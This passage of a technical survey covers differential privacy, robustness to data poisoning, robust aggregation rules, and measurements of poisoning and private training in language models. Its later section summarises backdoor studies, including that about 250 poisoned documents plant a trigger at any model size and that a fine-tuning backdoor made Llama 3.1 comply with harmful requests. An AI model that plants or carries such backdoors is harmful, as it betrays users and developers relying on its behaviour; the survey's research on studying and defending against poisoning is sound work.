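Designing for user-level privacy from the start is better. The algorithm first averages each user's m records, which reduces the random variation between users by a factor of √m, so less noise is needed to hide each user's contribution. *Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails* (2026) proves that the remaining error is at least of order σd/(εN√m), where σ is the standard deviation of each coordinate of a record. For pure differential privacy, *Private Mean Estimation with Person-Level Differential Privacy* (2024) gives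 a lower bound of the same form. The table compares the approaches for a trillion parameters, a billion users, a million records per user, σ = 1 and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Protection | Privacy error |
|---|---|
| Each record separately | 0.001 |
| Each user, averaging the user's records first | 1 |
| Each user, dividing the budget among records | 1,000 |

The sampling error is about 0.03, so record-level privacy is practically free here, while user-level privacy increases the error at least thirtyfold.

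The middle figure assumes that all users draw their records from the same distribution. Lasting differences between users do not average out, and if they are as large as √d, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect, the error returns to about 1,000. These differences therefore increase the error from user-level privacy as well as the damage from poisoning.

A developer can also make a guarantee look stronger than it is by applying it to only part of the process. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that when a developer adapts an existing model to a task through private fine-tuning, the guarantee protects only the fine-tuning data, not the data used to train the original model. They also criticise companies that collect data continuously, because each round adds to the total ε. A daily budget of ε = 1 could add up to 365 in a year.

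### When other people supply the secret

Even strict user-level privacy protects only what each user supplied. El-Mhamdi and colleagues list several ways one person's secrets end up in other people's data. Rumours about a celebrity spread on social media, and a careless employee may leak an industrial secret. One person's medical data can also reveal information about others, because many conditions are contagious or hereditary. American investigators identified the Golden State Killer from DNA evidence although they had no record of the murderer's own DNA.

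Suppose 20 friends, relatives and colleagues each mention a patient's illness in their messages, and each of them has user-level privacy with ε = 1. Removing the patient's own data leaves these messages in place. Removing all 20 people's data could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the formal protection for the patient is negligible.

Privacy for groups of 20 with a total ε of 1 would require ε = 0.05 for each user, which by the fingerprinting bound would make the minimum error 20 times as large. El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention correlated differential privacy, a definition that accounts for connections between people, and argue for treating privacy as a collective problem. For text, a developer would first have to find out who has written about whom. If thousands of people have repeated a secret, a group guarantee would have to cover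 all of them, and a model that satisfied it could learn very little from what thousands of people have in common.

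## Whether privacy and resistance to poisoning help or hinder each other

Differential privacy and resistance to poisoning both limit how much a few records can change the result. A private algorithm should therefore be somewhat robust, and a robust one should need little noise to become private. Theorists have proved versions of both statements for the case where users trust a server with their raw data. If users don't trust the server, each has to add noise to their data before sending it, and that noise can make poisoned data harder to detect.

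### From one record to many

Differential privacy limits the effect of changing one record, and therefore also limits the effect of changing k records, a property called group privacy. When δ = 0, changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most exp(ε), so an attacker who changes k records can multiply it by at most exp(kε).

Suppose an ε-differentially private algorithm has a 0.1% chance of failing on clean data, for example by exceeding some error limit. If an attacker changes 10 records, that probability grows by a factor of at most exp(10ε). At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 2.7, so the algorithm still fails at most 0.27% of the time. At ε = 3 the factor is about ten trillion, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

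A private algorithm withstands roughly 1/ε changed records. More precisely, Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023) show in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* that changing ln(1/γ)/ε records raises the failure probability by a factor of at most 1/γ, even if the attacker has seen the whole dataset. But 1/ε does not grow with the dataset. At ε = 0.1 it is ten records, which is only 0.001% of a dataset of one million.

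Group privacy does not lower the error floor for poisoned averages. In the tennis example, ten fakes among 100 accounts make an error of 5.6 percentage points unavoidable. At ε = 0.1, the usual noise for hiding one account in a count is about ten votes, or ten percentage points. The private count withstands ten fakes only because this noise already makes it inaccurate by about ten points.

*Privacy Induces Robustness* (Georgiev and Hopkins, 2022) shows that some private algorithms can withstand a fixed share of corrupted records, however large the dataset. These algorithms must almost never fail on clean data. With 10,000 records and ε = 0.1, corrupting 1% means changing 100 records, which can multiply the probability of failure by at most exp(10), or about 22,000. An algorithm that fails once in a billion runs on clean data would therefore fail at most once in about 45,000 runs on the corrupted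 data.

To estimate the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian with error α, the best private algorithms need on the order of d/(αε) records for privacy. They can lower their failure probability to about exp(−d) with only a constant factor more records. Group privacy then keeps the estimate likely to be accurate even after about d/ε records are changed, which is about a share α of the data if privacy accounts for most of the records needed. No method could do much better, because corrupting a share α of Gaussian data makes an error of about α unavoidable.

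The argument requires δ to be zero or extremely small, because each changed record adds another δ and multiplies the total from earlier changes. In the example with 100 changed records, a δ of one in a million grows to about 0.21. This requirement excludes many practical methods, including DP-SGD, whose Gaussian noise always leaves δ above zero.

### From a robust estimate to a private one

Getting privacy from robustness is harder than getting robustness from privacy, for two reasons given in *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (Kothari, Manurangsi and Velingker, 2021). Privacy has to hold for every possible dataset, while a robust method has to work only when the honest data are well behaved. Privacy also has to hide ordinary records, while a robust method has to resist only outliers. For example, the median income of a group is robust because a few false incomes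 barely move it, but it may be one person's exact income.

Dwork and Lei (2009), in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, gave the first general method, which they call propose-test-release. For the median of a million records, it works roughly as follows:

1. Privately estimate the width of the middle half of the data, and divide the number line into bins 1% as wide.
2. Count how many records would have to change to move the median out of its bin, and add noise to the count.
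3. If the noisy count is below about 193, try again with the bins shifted by half a width, and refuse to answer if that fails too.
4. Otherwise, publish the median with noise in proportion to the width of a bin.

For a bell-shaped distribution, a bin near the median contains about 5,400 records. In one of the two sets of bins, the median is at least a quarter of a bin's width from either edge, so moving it out of its bin would take more than 1,300 changes, and the test passes easily. The test may fail on unusual data, but because it is private, the refusal reveals little about any one record.

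According to Asi and colleagues, this approach gives an error about 1/ε times larger than necessary, or ten times larger at ε = 0.1. They found a better conversion, as did Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, independently, in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (2024). Both conversions score each candidate answer by the number of records that would have to change for the robust method to return that answer, or one very close to it. They then pick an answer at random, with probability proportional to exp(−ε · score/2).

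Suppose 1,001 people give their ages and the median is 40. There are 15 people of each nearby age, and the median person is in the middle of the 40-year-olds. At ε = 0.2, the probabilities are as follows.

| Candidate median | Records that must change | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 46% |
| 39 or 41 | 8 | 21% each |
| 38 or 42 | 23 | 4.6% each |
| 37 or 43 | 38 | 1.0% each |

The published age is within two years of the true median 97% of the time. It is also private, because changing one record changes each score by at most 1, and so changes each candidate's weight by a factor of at most exp(ε/2). The sum of the weights also changes by at most that factor, so each candidate's probability changes by a factor of at most exp(ε).

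The answer is accurate because answers with high scores are unlikely to be chosen. The likely answers are those the robust method would return after only a few changes to the data, and if the method is robust to that many changes, they are all close to the truth.

Asi and colleagues prove that this conversion is optimal up to a constant factor for estimating a single number. Privacy and robustness are almost the same requirement for such problems, because the smallest possible error under ε-differential privacy is about the same as when 1/ε records are corrupted. This equivalence holds up to a factor of log N in the number of corrupted records and slightly different failure probabilities.

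### What happens in many dimensions

The number of wrong candidates grows exponentially with the number of parameters, d. Each one is unlikely to be chosen, but together they may be more likely than the good answers unless their scores are at least about d/ε. The robust method therefore has to withstand about d/ε corrupted records instead of 1/ε.

For a Gaussian mean with d = 1,000 coordinates, a million records and ε = 1, d/ε is about 1,000 corrupted records, or 0.1% of the data, and the error is about 0.001. The fingerprinting bound gives an error of the same order. In high dimensions, hiding one person's record therefore reduces accuracy about as much as withstanding d/ε corrupted records.

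With a trillion parameters, a billion users and ε = 1, d/ε is a thousand times the number of users. No method withstands that much corruption, so the conversion provides no guarantee. This agrees with the earlier finding that pure differential privacy requires roughly as many users as parameters. Hopkins and colleagues also give a version for δ above zero, which returns no answer when the data look badly behaved and does not need the possible answers to lie in a known range. Its guarantee still requires on the order of d/ε records.

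The conversion can also require more data than necessary. For example, the general analysis requires about 100 million records at ε = 1 to estimate a Gaussian mean with a million coordinates to within 0.01 in each coordinate. Hopkins and colleagues use more detailed information about the robust method's possible answers to show that a few million records are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors.

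With enough records, one algorithm can provide both privacy and resistance to poisoning. Hopkins and colleagues give a private estimator for Gaussian means whose error is at most about α + η, where α is the error from sampling and privacy and η is the corrupted share of the records. Their guarantee assumes that all honest records come from the same distribution, so it does not remove the error floor that applies when users differ.

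### Computing the answers

Computing the scores directly requires searching through all possible changes to the data, which takes exponential time. For some problems, researchers have replaced this search with convex optimisation. Kothari and colleagues gave the first polynomial-time algorithm that estimates a covariance both privately and robustly without assumptions about how much the variance differs between directions. For data with d coordinates, it needs on the order of d⁸ records, while the version by Hopkins and colleagues needs about d². Ignoring other factors, this reduces the requirement for 100 coordinates from 10¹⁶ records to 10,000.

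A private algorithm that almost never fails is also robust, so limits on fast robust algorithms can also apply to fast private ones. Suppose only 100 of a million coordinates of a Gaussian mean are nonzero. Ignoring constants, about 1,400 records are enough to find them with unlimited computing time, but fast robust algorithms need about 10,000, assuming a widely believed conjecture about finding hidden groups in random networks. Georgiev and Hopkins therefore expect a fast private algorithm that almost never fails to need about as many.

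Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*, find a similar gap for ordinary averages. With 1,000 coordinates, 100,000 records and ε = 1, a slow algorithm can privately estimate the sample mean with an error of about 0.01. According to a standard heuristic for what fast algorithms can do, the best one that almost never fails has an error of about 0.03. Both errors are small compared with the sampling error of 0.1, so the gap matters little to someone estimating the population mean.

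### When users do not trust the server

A poll shows how privacy can help attackers. Suppose a million people answer a yes-or-no question, and half of the honest ones would say yes. For local privacy with ε = 0.1, each phone sends the true answer with probability 52.5% and the opposite answer otherwise. The server would receive 52.5% yes if everybody's true answer was yes, and 47.5% if nobody's was. To estimate the true share, it has to rescale this five-point range to 100 points, which multiplies every deviation by 20, including any that attackers cause.

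Suppose 1% of the accounts are fake and always send yes. They raise the share of yes answers from 50% to 50.5%, and the server's estimate rises to 60%. No filter can pick out the fakes, because half a million honest phones also sent yes. A trusted server would receive the true answers and add noise of about ten votes to the total, so the fakes would raise the result only to about 50.5%.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, prove a general bound for this setting. Each of N users holds m records, f users are corrupted, and every honest user's messages must satisfy record-level privacy before they reach the server. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with users' data scaled to length 1, the excess loss is at least

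d/(ε²Nm²) + (f/N) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/N) · G².

The first term is the error due to privacy alone, and the last is the known minimum error when users differ. The middle term is the additional error from requiring both privacy and resistance to poisoning.

To prove the first term, Allouah and colleagues run the algorithm on N copies of a single dataset. Each copy has privacy ε, but the underlying dataset has only a weaker guarantee of about ε√N. Applying the fingerprinting bound at that weaker privacy level gives the first term.

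To derive the middle term, Allouah and colleagues reduce the problem to one dimension. They fill f users' datasets with −1 and all but one of the others with +1, and let the last user's dataset be arbitrary. Without attackers, the last user's average would have a weight of only 1/N, so the algorithm could be accurate overall while estimating that average poorly. But a robust algorithm must be accurate whichever f users are corrupted. They argue that it must then estimate the last user's average with a squared error of at most about (N − f)/(f + 1) times its overall error. Privacy prevents it from estimating one user's average with a squared error below about 1/(ε²m²), which gives the middle term.

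### How much the middle term matters

The full theorem requires an extremely small privacy budget:

ε ≤ 1/(4√(2N · ln(m + 1))).

For 1,000 users with 1,000 records each, the proof of the first term requires ε to be at most 0.0021, but Allouah and colleagues prove the middle term separately for any ε below 1. The separate proof covers only algorithms whose error is at most (f + 1)/(100(N − f)), so with 100 corrupted users among 1,000, it cannot establish a floor above about 0.001.

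The middle term is also often smaller than the others. It exceeds the privacy term only if there are more corrupted users than parameters, and it exceeds the last term only if 1/(εm) is larger than G. Both conditions can hold in a poll, which estimates one number and takes one record from each person. With a trillion parameters and a million corrupted users, the middle term is one-millionth of the privacy term. For large models, the bound therefore gives little reason to think that combining the two protections reduces accuracy much more than local privacy alone.

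This is true only if the server uses a suitable averaging rule. Suppose 100,000 users each send a vector of 10,000 coordinates, with noise of standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, so that a typical message has length 100. If 1% of the users are corrupted and all send the same vector of length 100, none of them stands out by its length, but they shift the average by 1. This adds 1 to the squared error, while the noise from the honest users adds only 0.1.

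A rule that checks the variance in each direction does much better. The honest noise has a variance of less than 2 in any one direction, while the attackers create a variance of about 100 in the direction of their attack. To avoid detection, they have to shorten their vectors to a length of about 10, which shifts the average by 0.1. The squared error is then 0.01, a tenth of the error from the noise. This matches the formula, since there are ten times as many parameters as attackers.

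Many real systems use simpler rules. In their position paper, Allouah and colleagues cite an experiment in which hospitals trained a shared model to detect pneumonia. Poisoning 10% of the hospitals reduced the model's accuracy from 85% to worse than chance, and nobody detected the attack. Allouah and colleagues partly blame privacy noise for masking the outliers.

### An optimal rule and a faster one

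Allouah and colleagues match their lower bound, up to a logarithmic factor, with SMEA. SMEA searches for the N − f vectors that agree best, which takes exponential time, so they tested it only with seven users and a model of 69 parameters.

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, replace this search with a filter called CAF. It starts by giving every vector a weight of 1 and then repeats these steps:

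1. Compute the weighted average and the direction in which the vectors vary most.
2. If this variance is the smallest so far, remember the average.
3. Reduce each vector's weight in proportion to its squared distance from the average along that direction, so that the most extreme vector gets a weight of zero.

CAF stops when the total weight falls below N − 2f and returns the average it stored. Earlier filters of this kind needed a limit on how much honest vectors vary, but CAF needs only a limit on the number of corrupted users. With 10 corrupted users among 100, CAF takes at most about 20 rounds, while SMEA would have to compare trillions of groups. CAF's proven limit on the squared error is only 1.5 times as high as SMEA's.

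The position paper describes CAF as still too slow for large models, because its running time grows with d³, where d is the number of parameters. In their experiments, Allouah and colleagues avoided this by approximating the direction of greatest variance, which takes time proportional to f · N · d · log d for N users and f attackers. Even so, a single step with a trillion parameters, a billion users and a million attackers would take about 10²⁸ operations, so the server would have to use far fewer users at each step.

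CAF also handled noise better than simpler rules in a test on MNIST with a trusted server, record-level privacy at ε = 13.7 and five of the 15 users malicious. When the attackers reversed their labels, CAF reached about 90% accuracy, almost as high as training without attackers. The simpler rules were the trimmed mean and two kinds of median, and the best of them reached just above 50%.

### Why more noise can first hurt and then help

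The bounds so far concern how well a model fits the honest users' training data. In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (July 2026), Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues examined the generalisation error, the difference between a model's loss on new data and on its training data. They found that this error first rises and then falls as local privacy gets stricter.

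They explain this with an attack like the one in their earlier paper. Byzantine users watch for a single training example and push the model in a direction that depends on whether they detect it. SMEA limits the push to roughly the spread of the honest messages.

Privacy noise increases the spread of honest messages, which lets the attackers push harder, but it also makes the example harder for them to detect. While the noise is low, they still have a reasonable chance of detecting the example, so more noise means more damage. At high noise levels they can hardly detect it at all. Boudou and colleagues also assume that the loss has an upper limit, which limits the damage from a successful attack, so the expected damage falls towards zero as ε does. More noise starts to reduce the expected damage when ε drops below some constant times √ln(1/δ).

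The experiments used seven users, one of them Byzantine, with 200 training examples per honest user. The error rose and then fell in logistic regression on artificial data and on MNIST. A small neural network on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern, though the results were harder to interpret. The Byzantine user ran a standard attack that does not try to detect examples, so the pattern does not depend on the attack in the proof.

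At high noise levels, generalisation error falls close to zero because a model that consists almost entirely of noise does equally badly on old and new data. Boudou and colleagues also note that, at practical privacy budgets, more privacy usually makes generalisation error worse.

### Replacing trust with shared secrets

Users can avoid much of the accuracy loss from local privacy without trusting the server if they share secrets with each other. In CafCor, the training method that Allouah and colleagues built around CAF, each pair of users agrees on a random number generator that nobody else can predict. One user adds the generator's output to their message, and the other subtracts it from theirs.

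Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem hold the values 1, 0 and 1. Ana and Ben share the number 40, Ana and Cem share −15, and Ben and Cem share 22. The first person named in each pair adds the shared number.

- Ana sends 1 + 40 − 15 = 26.
- Ben sends 0 − 40 + 22 = −18.
- Cem sends 1 + 15 − 22 = −6.

Each message reveals little on its own, but together they add up to 2, the correct total. Each user also adds a little independent noise to make the total private.

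Corrupted users weaken this protection. They can give their secrets to the server or send messages that do not cancel, so the noise must be large enough to allow for that. When d is at least N, CafCor's squared error from privacy is of order (f + 1)d/(N²ε²), up to logarithmic factors. This is f + 1 times the error with a trusted server, so the two errors are close only when f, the number of corrupted users, is very small.

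The table compares the options for a trillion parameters, a billion users and user-level privacy with ε = 1. It gives errors as multiples of the squared maximum length of a user's gradient, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An algorithm that always outputs zero has an error of at most 1.

| Trust required | 1,000 corrupted users | 1,000,000 corrupted users |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted server | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
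| Shared secrets, with CAF | 0.001 | 1 |
| Nobody (local privacy) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If one user in a thousand is corrupted, the guarantee with shared secrets is no better than the guarantee from ignoring the data. Replacing the CAF averaging rule with the trimmed mean makes the guaranteed error N times as large, which is worse than with local privacy alone. Allouah and colleagues do not know whether any method that relies on shared secrets could do better than CafCor.

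The experiments with CafCor look more promising but used very weak privacy. With 100 users, five of them malicious, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on MNIST, the same as private training with a trusted server and no attackers. Training under local privacy barely exceeded 30%. CafCor's ε was 27.8, which allows one user's data to make an outcome more than a trillion times as likely. All honest users also drew their data from the same distribution.

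Whether privacy and robustness conflict thus depends mainly on whom users have to trust. A company that trains a language model on text from the web already has the raw text, so it is in the position of a trusted server, whether or not the people who wrote the text agreed to that. Protecting the published model's privacy need not make poisoning harder for such a company to resist, and strict privacy even gives some protection against it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' argument still holds in this case, because it relies on separate error floors for poisoning and privacy, not on each making the other worse. Phones that train a shared model for a server they do not trust face both floors, and attackers can also hide in the noise added for privacy.

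## Poisoning and privacy measured in large language models

Most of the experiments described so far used small classifiers, usually of images. Researchers have since measured poisoning and privacy in language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Some studies measure whether a hidden trigger works, others how much the model's overall quality drops, and others how much training data it leaks. A large effect on one of these outcomes can come with no effect on the other two.

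*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists attack success separately from clean performance, which is how well a poisoned model does on ordinary inputs. A successful backdoor shows that an accurate model can be insecure, but it doesn't show whether securing the model would make it less accurate, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue it would.

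### About 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Some models of each size were trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and others at the two smallest sizes were trained on half or twice as many. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions.

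Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the trained model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. To detect gibberish, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log probability per token. A text with a perplexity of 20 is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 20 equally likely tokens.

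An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

In other experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training a half-trained open model, Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that included examples that switched from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Poisoned examples were less effective when many fell into the same training step. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs both a certain number of examples and a certain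 number of successive steps to learn the behaviour.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made Llama 3.1, a chatbot model with 8 billion parameters, comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. According to a formula fitted to the results, an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The number depends more on the training procedure. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, raised the number of examples needed from 20 to 90.

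### Why the number does not grow

Honest documents never contain the trigger, so every example of what follows it comes from a poisoned document, even if poisoned documents make up only 0.00016% of the dataset. Adding more honest text does not change this.

The trigger's absence from ordinary text also explains why the backdoor does not lower ordinary accuracy. The model's behavior after the trigger does not affect its average loss on clean text. Souly and colleagues checked this on a version of Pythia trained on 143,000 batches, five of them fully poisoned. On eight standard benchmarks, no score differed from the clean model's by more than one percentage point.

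The experiments therefore do not test the lower bound on error in averages estimated from poisoned data, or Kearns and Li's lower bound on overall error, which is only about 0.00016% when 0.00016% of the data is poisoned. The results agree with the Lethal Dose Conjecture, but only in the special case where no honest data address the question. A proper test of the conjecture would plant a false answer to a question that honest documents also answer, and vary the number of those honest documents.

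A learner that fits every singleton, as it should under the memorisation theorems, might pick up a rule from one poisoned document, but these models failed to do so even from 100. The comparison is loose, since a model can memorise a document's wording without applying its pattern to new prompts. Still, it suggests that corrupting a rare fact in a real language model may take more than the single poisoned example that the theory implies.

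The evidence is weakest on the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Souly and colleagues imitated this stage by training backdoored models to answer German requests in English. The backdoor almost disappeared from Pythia, and about 100 such examples cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. Continued training on clean text also weakened backdoors, though slowly. An earlier study they cite found backdoors that survived safety training, especially in larger models, but those backdoors were not planted during pretraining (the initial training on general text). Souly and colleagues also did not test models above 13 billion parameters, complex behaviours such as harmful actions by an AI agent, or defences that filter the data before training.

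### How overall quality falls as poison increases

A few hundred poisoned documents are far too few to measurably change a model's average quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, used much larger shares of poison. They trained models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text in which a known share η of the tokens was poisoned. The poison was short chats in which a trigger in the user's message led to random characters or a switch to French.

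Each poisoned model was compared with a clean model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, using ordinary text that neither had been trained on. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, C · ηᵃ, with a non-integer exponent a.

At the end of the planned training, both C and a were larger for bigger models. A larger C means more damage at a given share, and a larger a means that the damage shrinks faster as the share falls. Halder and colleagues report that the exponent a was near 1 early in training, then fell in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones.

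The fractional exponent is surprising because smooth models predict a square law. Take a model with one parameter θ. Honest text has a loss of ½θ², which is lowest at 0, and poisoned text has a loss of ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1. Training on the mixture minimises

(1 − η) · ½θ² + η · ½(θ − 1)²,

and the minimum is at θ = η. The honest loss there is ½η², so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage.

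Halder and colleagues prove that this holds for a broad class of smooth losses that curve upwards in every direction around their honest minimum. Poison shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to η. Because the honest loss is flat at its minimum, this small shift raises it in proportion to η². If training stops before the minimum, the slope adds a term proportional to η, but smoothness still rules out fractional powers of η.

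### How heavy-tailed data break the square law

Data are heavy-tailed when extreme values are fairly common. Suppose a learner estimates an average from honest values that exceed u with probability about 1/u³. To limit the influence of poisoned data, the learner caps every value at a threshold τ.

Cutting values off at a threshold τ removes some honest signal, which causes an error of about 1/τ². A poisoned value can still be as large as τ, so the poison causes an error of about ητ. Raising τ reduces the first error and increases the second. The two are equal when τ is about η^(−1/3).

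If 0.1% of the data are poisoned, the best threshold is about 10 and each error is about 0.01, so the squared loss is of order 0.0001, compared with 0.000001 under the square law. The loss is proportional to η^(4/3). For a tail that falls as 1/u^q, the exponent is 2 − 2/q, which approaches 2 as extreme values become rarer.

Language-model training has no explicit threshold of this kind, but Halder and colleagues suggest that training time plays the same role. A model learns slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat, so a short run misses some of the honest signal. A longer run recovers it but also gives the poison more time to act in those directions, where a weak push can move the parameters a long way. This explanation requires the flat directions to be heavy-tailed too, which measurements on a model with 168 million parameters support. It also assumes that the training runs happened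 to end near the point where the two effects balance, which nobody has shown.

The amount of honest data per parameter can also change the exponent. In a simplified regression with d parameters and n examples, Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent is 2 − 2/q if n is far larger than d, but q/(q + 2) if the ratio of d to n stays fixed while η shrinks. For q = 3, these are 1.33 and 0.6, so a tenfold cut in poison reduces the damage about 21-fold in the first case and fourfold in the second.

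A large training set has enough clean examples to dilute the effect of poisoned ones on every parameter. When data is scarce, the poisoned examples leave most parameters unaffected, but the parameters they do affect have too few clean examples to outweigh them. Facts that appear rarely in the training data are vulnerable for the same reason.

The lower bounds on error for poisoned averages also depend on the assumptions about the honest data. For a fixed radius Δ, the unavoidable loss is proportional to η² when η is small. For a fixed spread G², it is proportional to η. An exponent between 1 and 2 is compatible with either bound. The experiments do support the general claim that quality falls as the poisoned share rises.

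However, we can infer little from them about how high the floor is. Halder and colleagues trained without a robust averaging rule, so a better defence might have reduced the loss. Their poison was also not designed to do as much damage as possible, so a better attack might have increased it. Some of the loss may come from training on fewer honest tokens rather than from manipulation, since the poisoned and clean models were trained on the same total number of tokens. Halder and colleagues also warn that the law may not extend to very small shares of poison, which matter most for web data.

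### Scaling laws for private training

The privacy bounds are easier to compare with practice, because developers can choose ε and measure the effect on accuracy. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), McKenna, Huang and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words. They used DP-SGD, which shortens overlong gradients and adds noise, and tested 18 noise levels as well as training without noise. From the results, they predicted how best to use a given amount of computation, data and privacy budget. The privacy guarantee covers one sequence of 512 tokens from each person.

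With data from 100 million people and 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. For ε between 1 and 10, the best private models are trained on between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual 20.

In private training with data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the gains from extra computation level off at around 10²⁰ operations, when the best model has 114 million parameters. Non-private models keep improving well beyond that. To train a model with a billion parameters optimally, McKenna and colleagues suggest data from a billion people, 10²³ operations and an ε of about 10.

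Both of these private models have about one parameter per person. This agrees in direction with the privacy bounds, which imply an error that rises with the number of parameters and falls with the number of people. The match with El-Mhamdi and colleagues' condition that users should outnumber parameters is probably partly a coincidence, because the ratio depends on ε and on the amount of computation, and the fitted quantity is the loss on text, not the distance between two averages.

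At ε = 1,000, private training did much worse than the lower bounds require. Under the bounds, the error due to privacy can shrink in proportion to 1/ε, so it could be almost zero at this setting. Yet the best number of tokens per parameter was closer to the number at ε = 1 than to the number without privacy. A formal guarantee with ε = 1,000 gives practically no protection against someone testing whether a person's data were used. DP-SGD can therefore reduce accuracy substantially even when its guarantee is this weak, and no known theorem shows that the loss is unavoidable.

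### VaultGemma

Google used these scaling laws to build VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model released in September 2025. It was then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start, and researchers were still using it as their example of private pretraining a year later. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google trained the model on the same 13 trillion tokens as Gemma 2, a non-private model with 27 billion parameters.

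Training took 100,000 steps, each on about 518,000 sequences. That adds up to about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through the data and 53,000 tokens per parameter.

The batches were so large because averaging over more sequences reduces the noise. The noise in each coordinate of the summed gradient had a standard deviation of 0.614 times the maximum length of one sequence's gradient. Over a billion coordinates, the noise vector is about 19,400 times as long as that maximum. Dividing by the 518,000 sequences in a batch reduces it to about 4% of the maximum. With the same noise and a batch of 1,000, it would be 19 times the maximum. The noise therefore scales with the factor √d/N from the privacy bounds, where N now counts sequences in a batch instead of users.

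The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma (1 billion) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SocialIQA (everyday situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not given |
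| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

In their blog post *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) put the gap between private and non-private models at roughly five years of progress. The gap is smallest on questions about everyday situations and largest on trivia, where VaultGemma answered fewer than a third as many questions correctly as Gemma 3. The memorisation theorems predict this pattern, since common sense recurs throughout the training data and many trivia answers do not. But Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe, so privacy may not account for the whole gap.

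The protection is also weaker than the small ε suggests, because it applies to each sequence separately. Google sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate sequence. Simply adding the ε of each copy gives a total of 14 for seven copies, the value that El-Mhamdi and colleagues criticised in Apple's system. Sinha and McKenna write that user-level privacy would be a better choice where developers can tell which data belong to which user. Developers usually cannot tell this for a mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles.

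VaultGemma shows that a private model with a billion parameters is possible at a modest ε, which is more than the largest error figures, taken literally, would suggest. It does not show that such a model can match the best non-private ones, or that the method would work with a trillion parameters and user-level privacy.

### Which facts a private model learns

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tested VaultGemma's knowledge by having it write encyclopedia articles from their titles. An automated checker split each article into claims and compared them with the real Wikipedia article. On AI topics, the Wikipedia articles supported 43% of VaultGemma's claims and 52% of Gemma 3's. On science topics, the figures were 40% and 50%.

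GPT-2 also scored 39% on the science topics, although the articles dated from after 2020 and could not have been in its training data. They were probably in VaultGemma's, so private training may have left VaultGemma with little benefit from training on them for these topics. Small differences in these scores mean little, because human raters agreed only moderately with the automated checker when Ramesh and colleagues compared them on other models.

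The private model made false claims about what it had failed to learn, instead of just writing less about it. Ramesh and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model that predicts each word from the one before it. Of 25,000 possible statements, 2,000 were true, and the training set contained 200 examples. The noise added to the word counts for privacy gave some probability to word pairs that never occurred, and the share of false statements rose with the noise.

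They then measured how often a fact must appear before a privately trained model learns it. The facts were invented, such as the capital of a fictional country, and each appeared between one and 60 times in every pass through the data. When trained without privacy, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none. A version trained from scratch did worse, needing 30 appearances per pass even at ε = 1,311.

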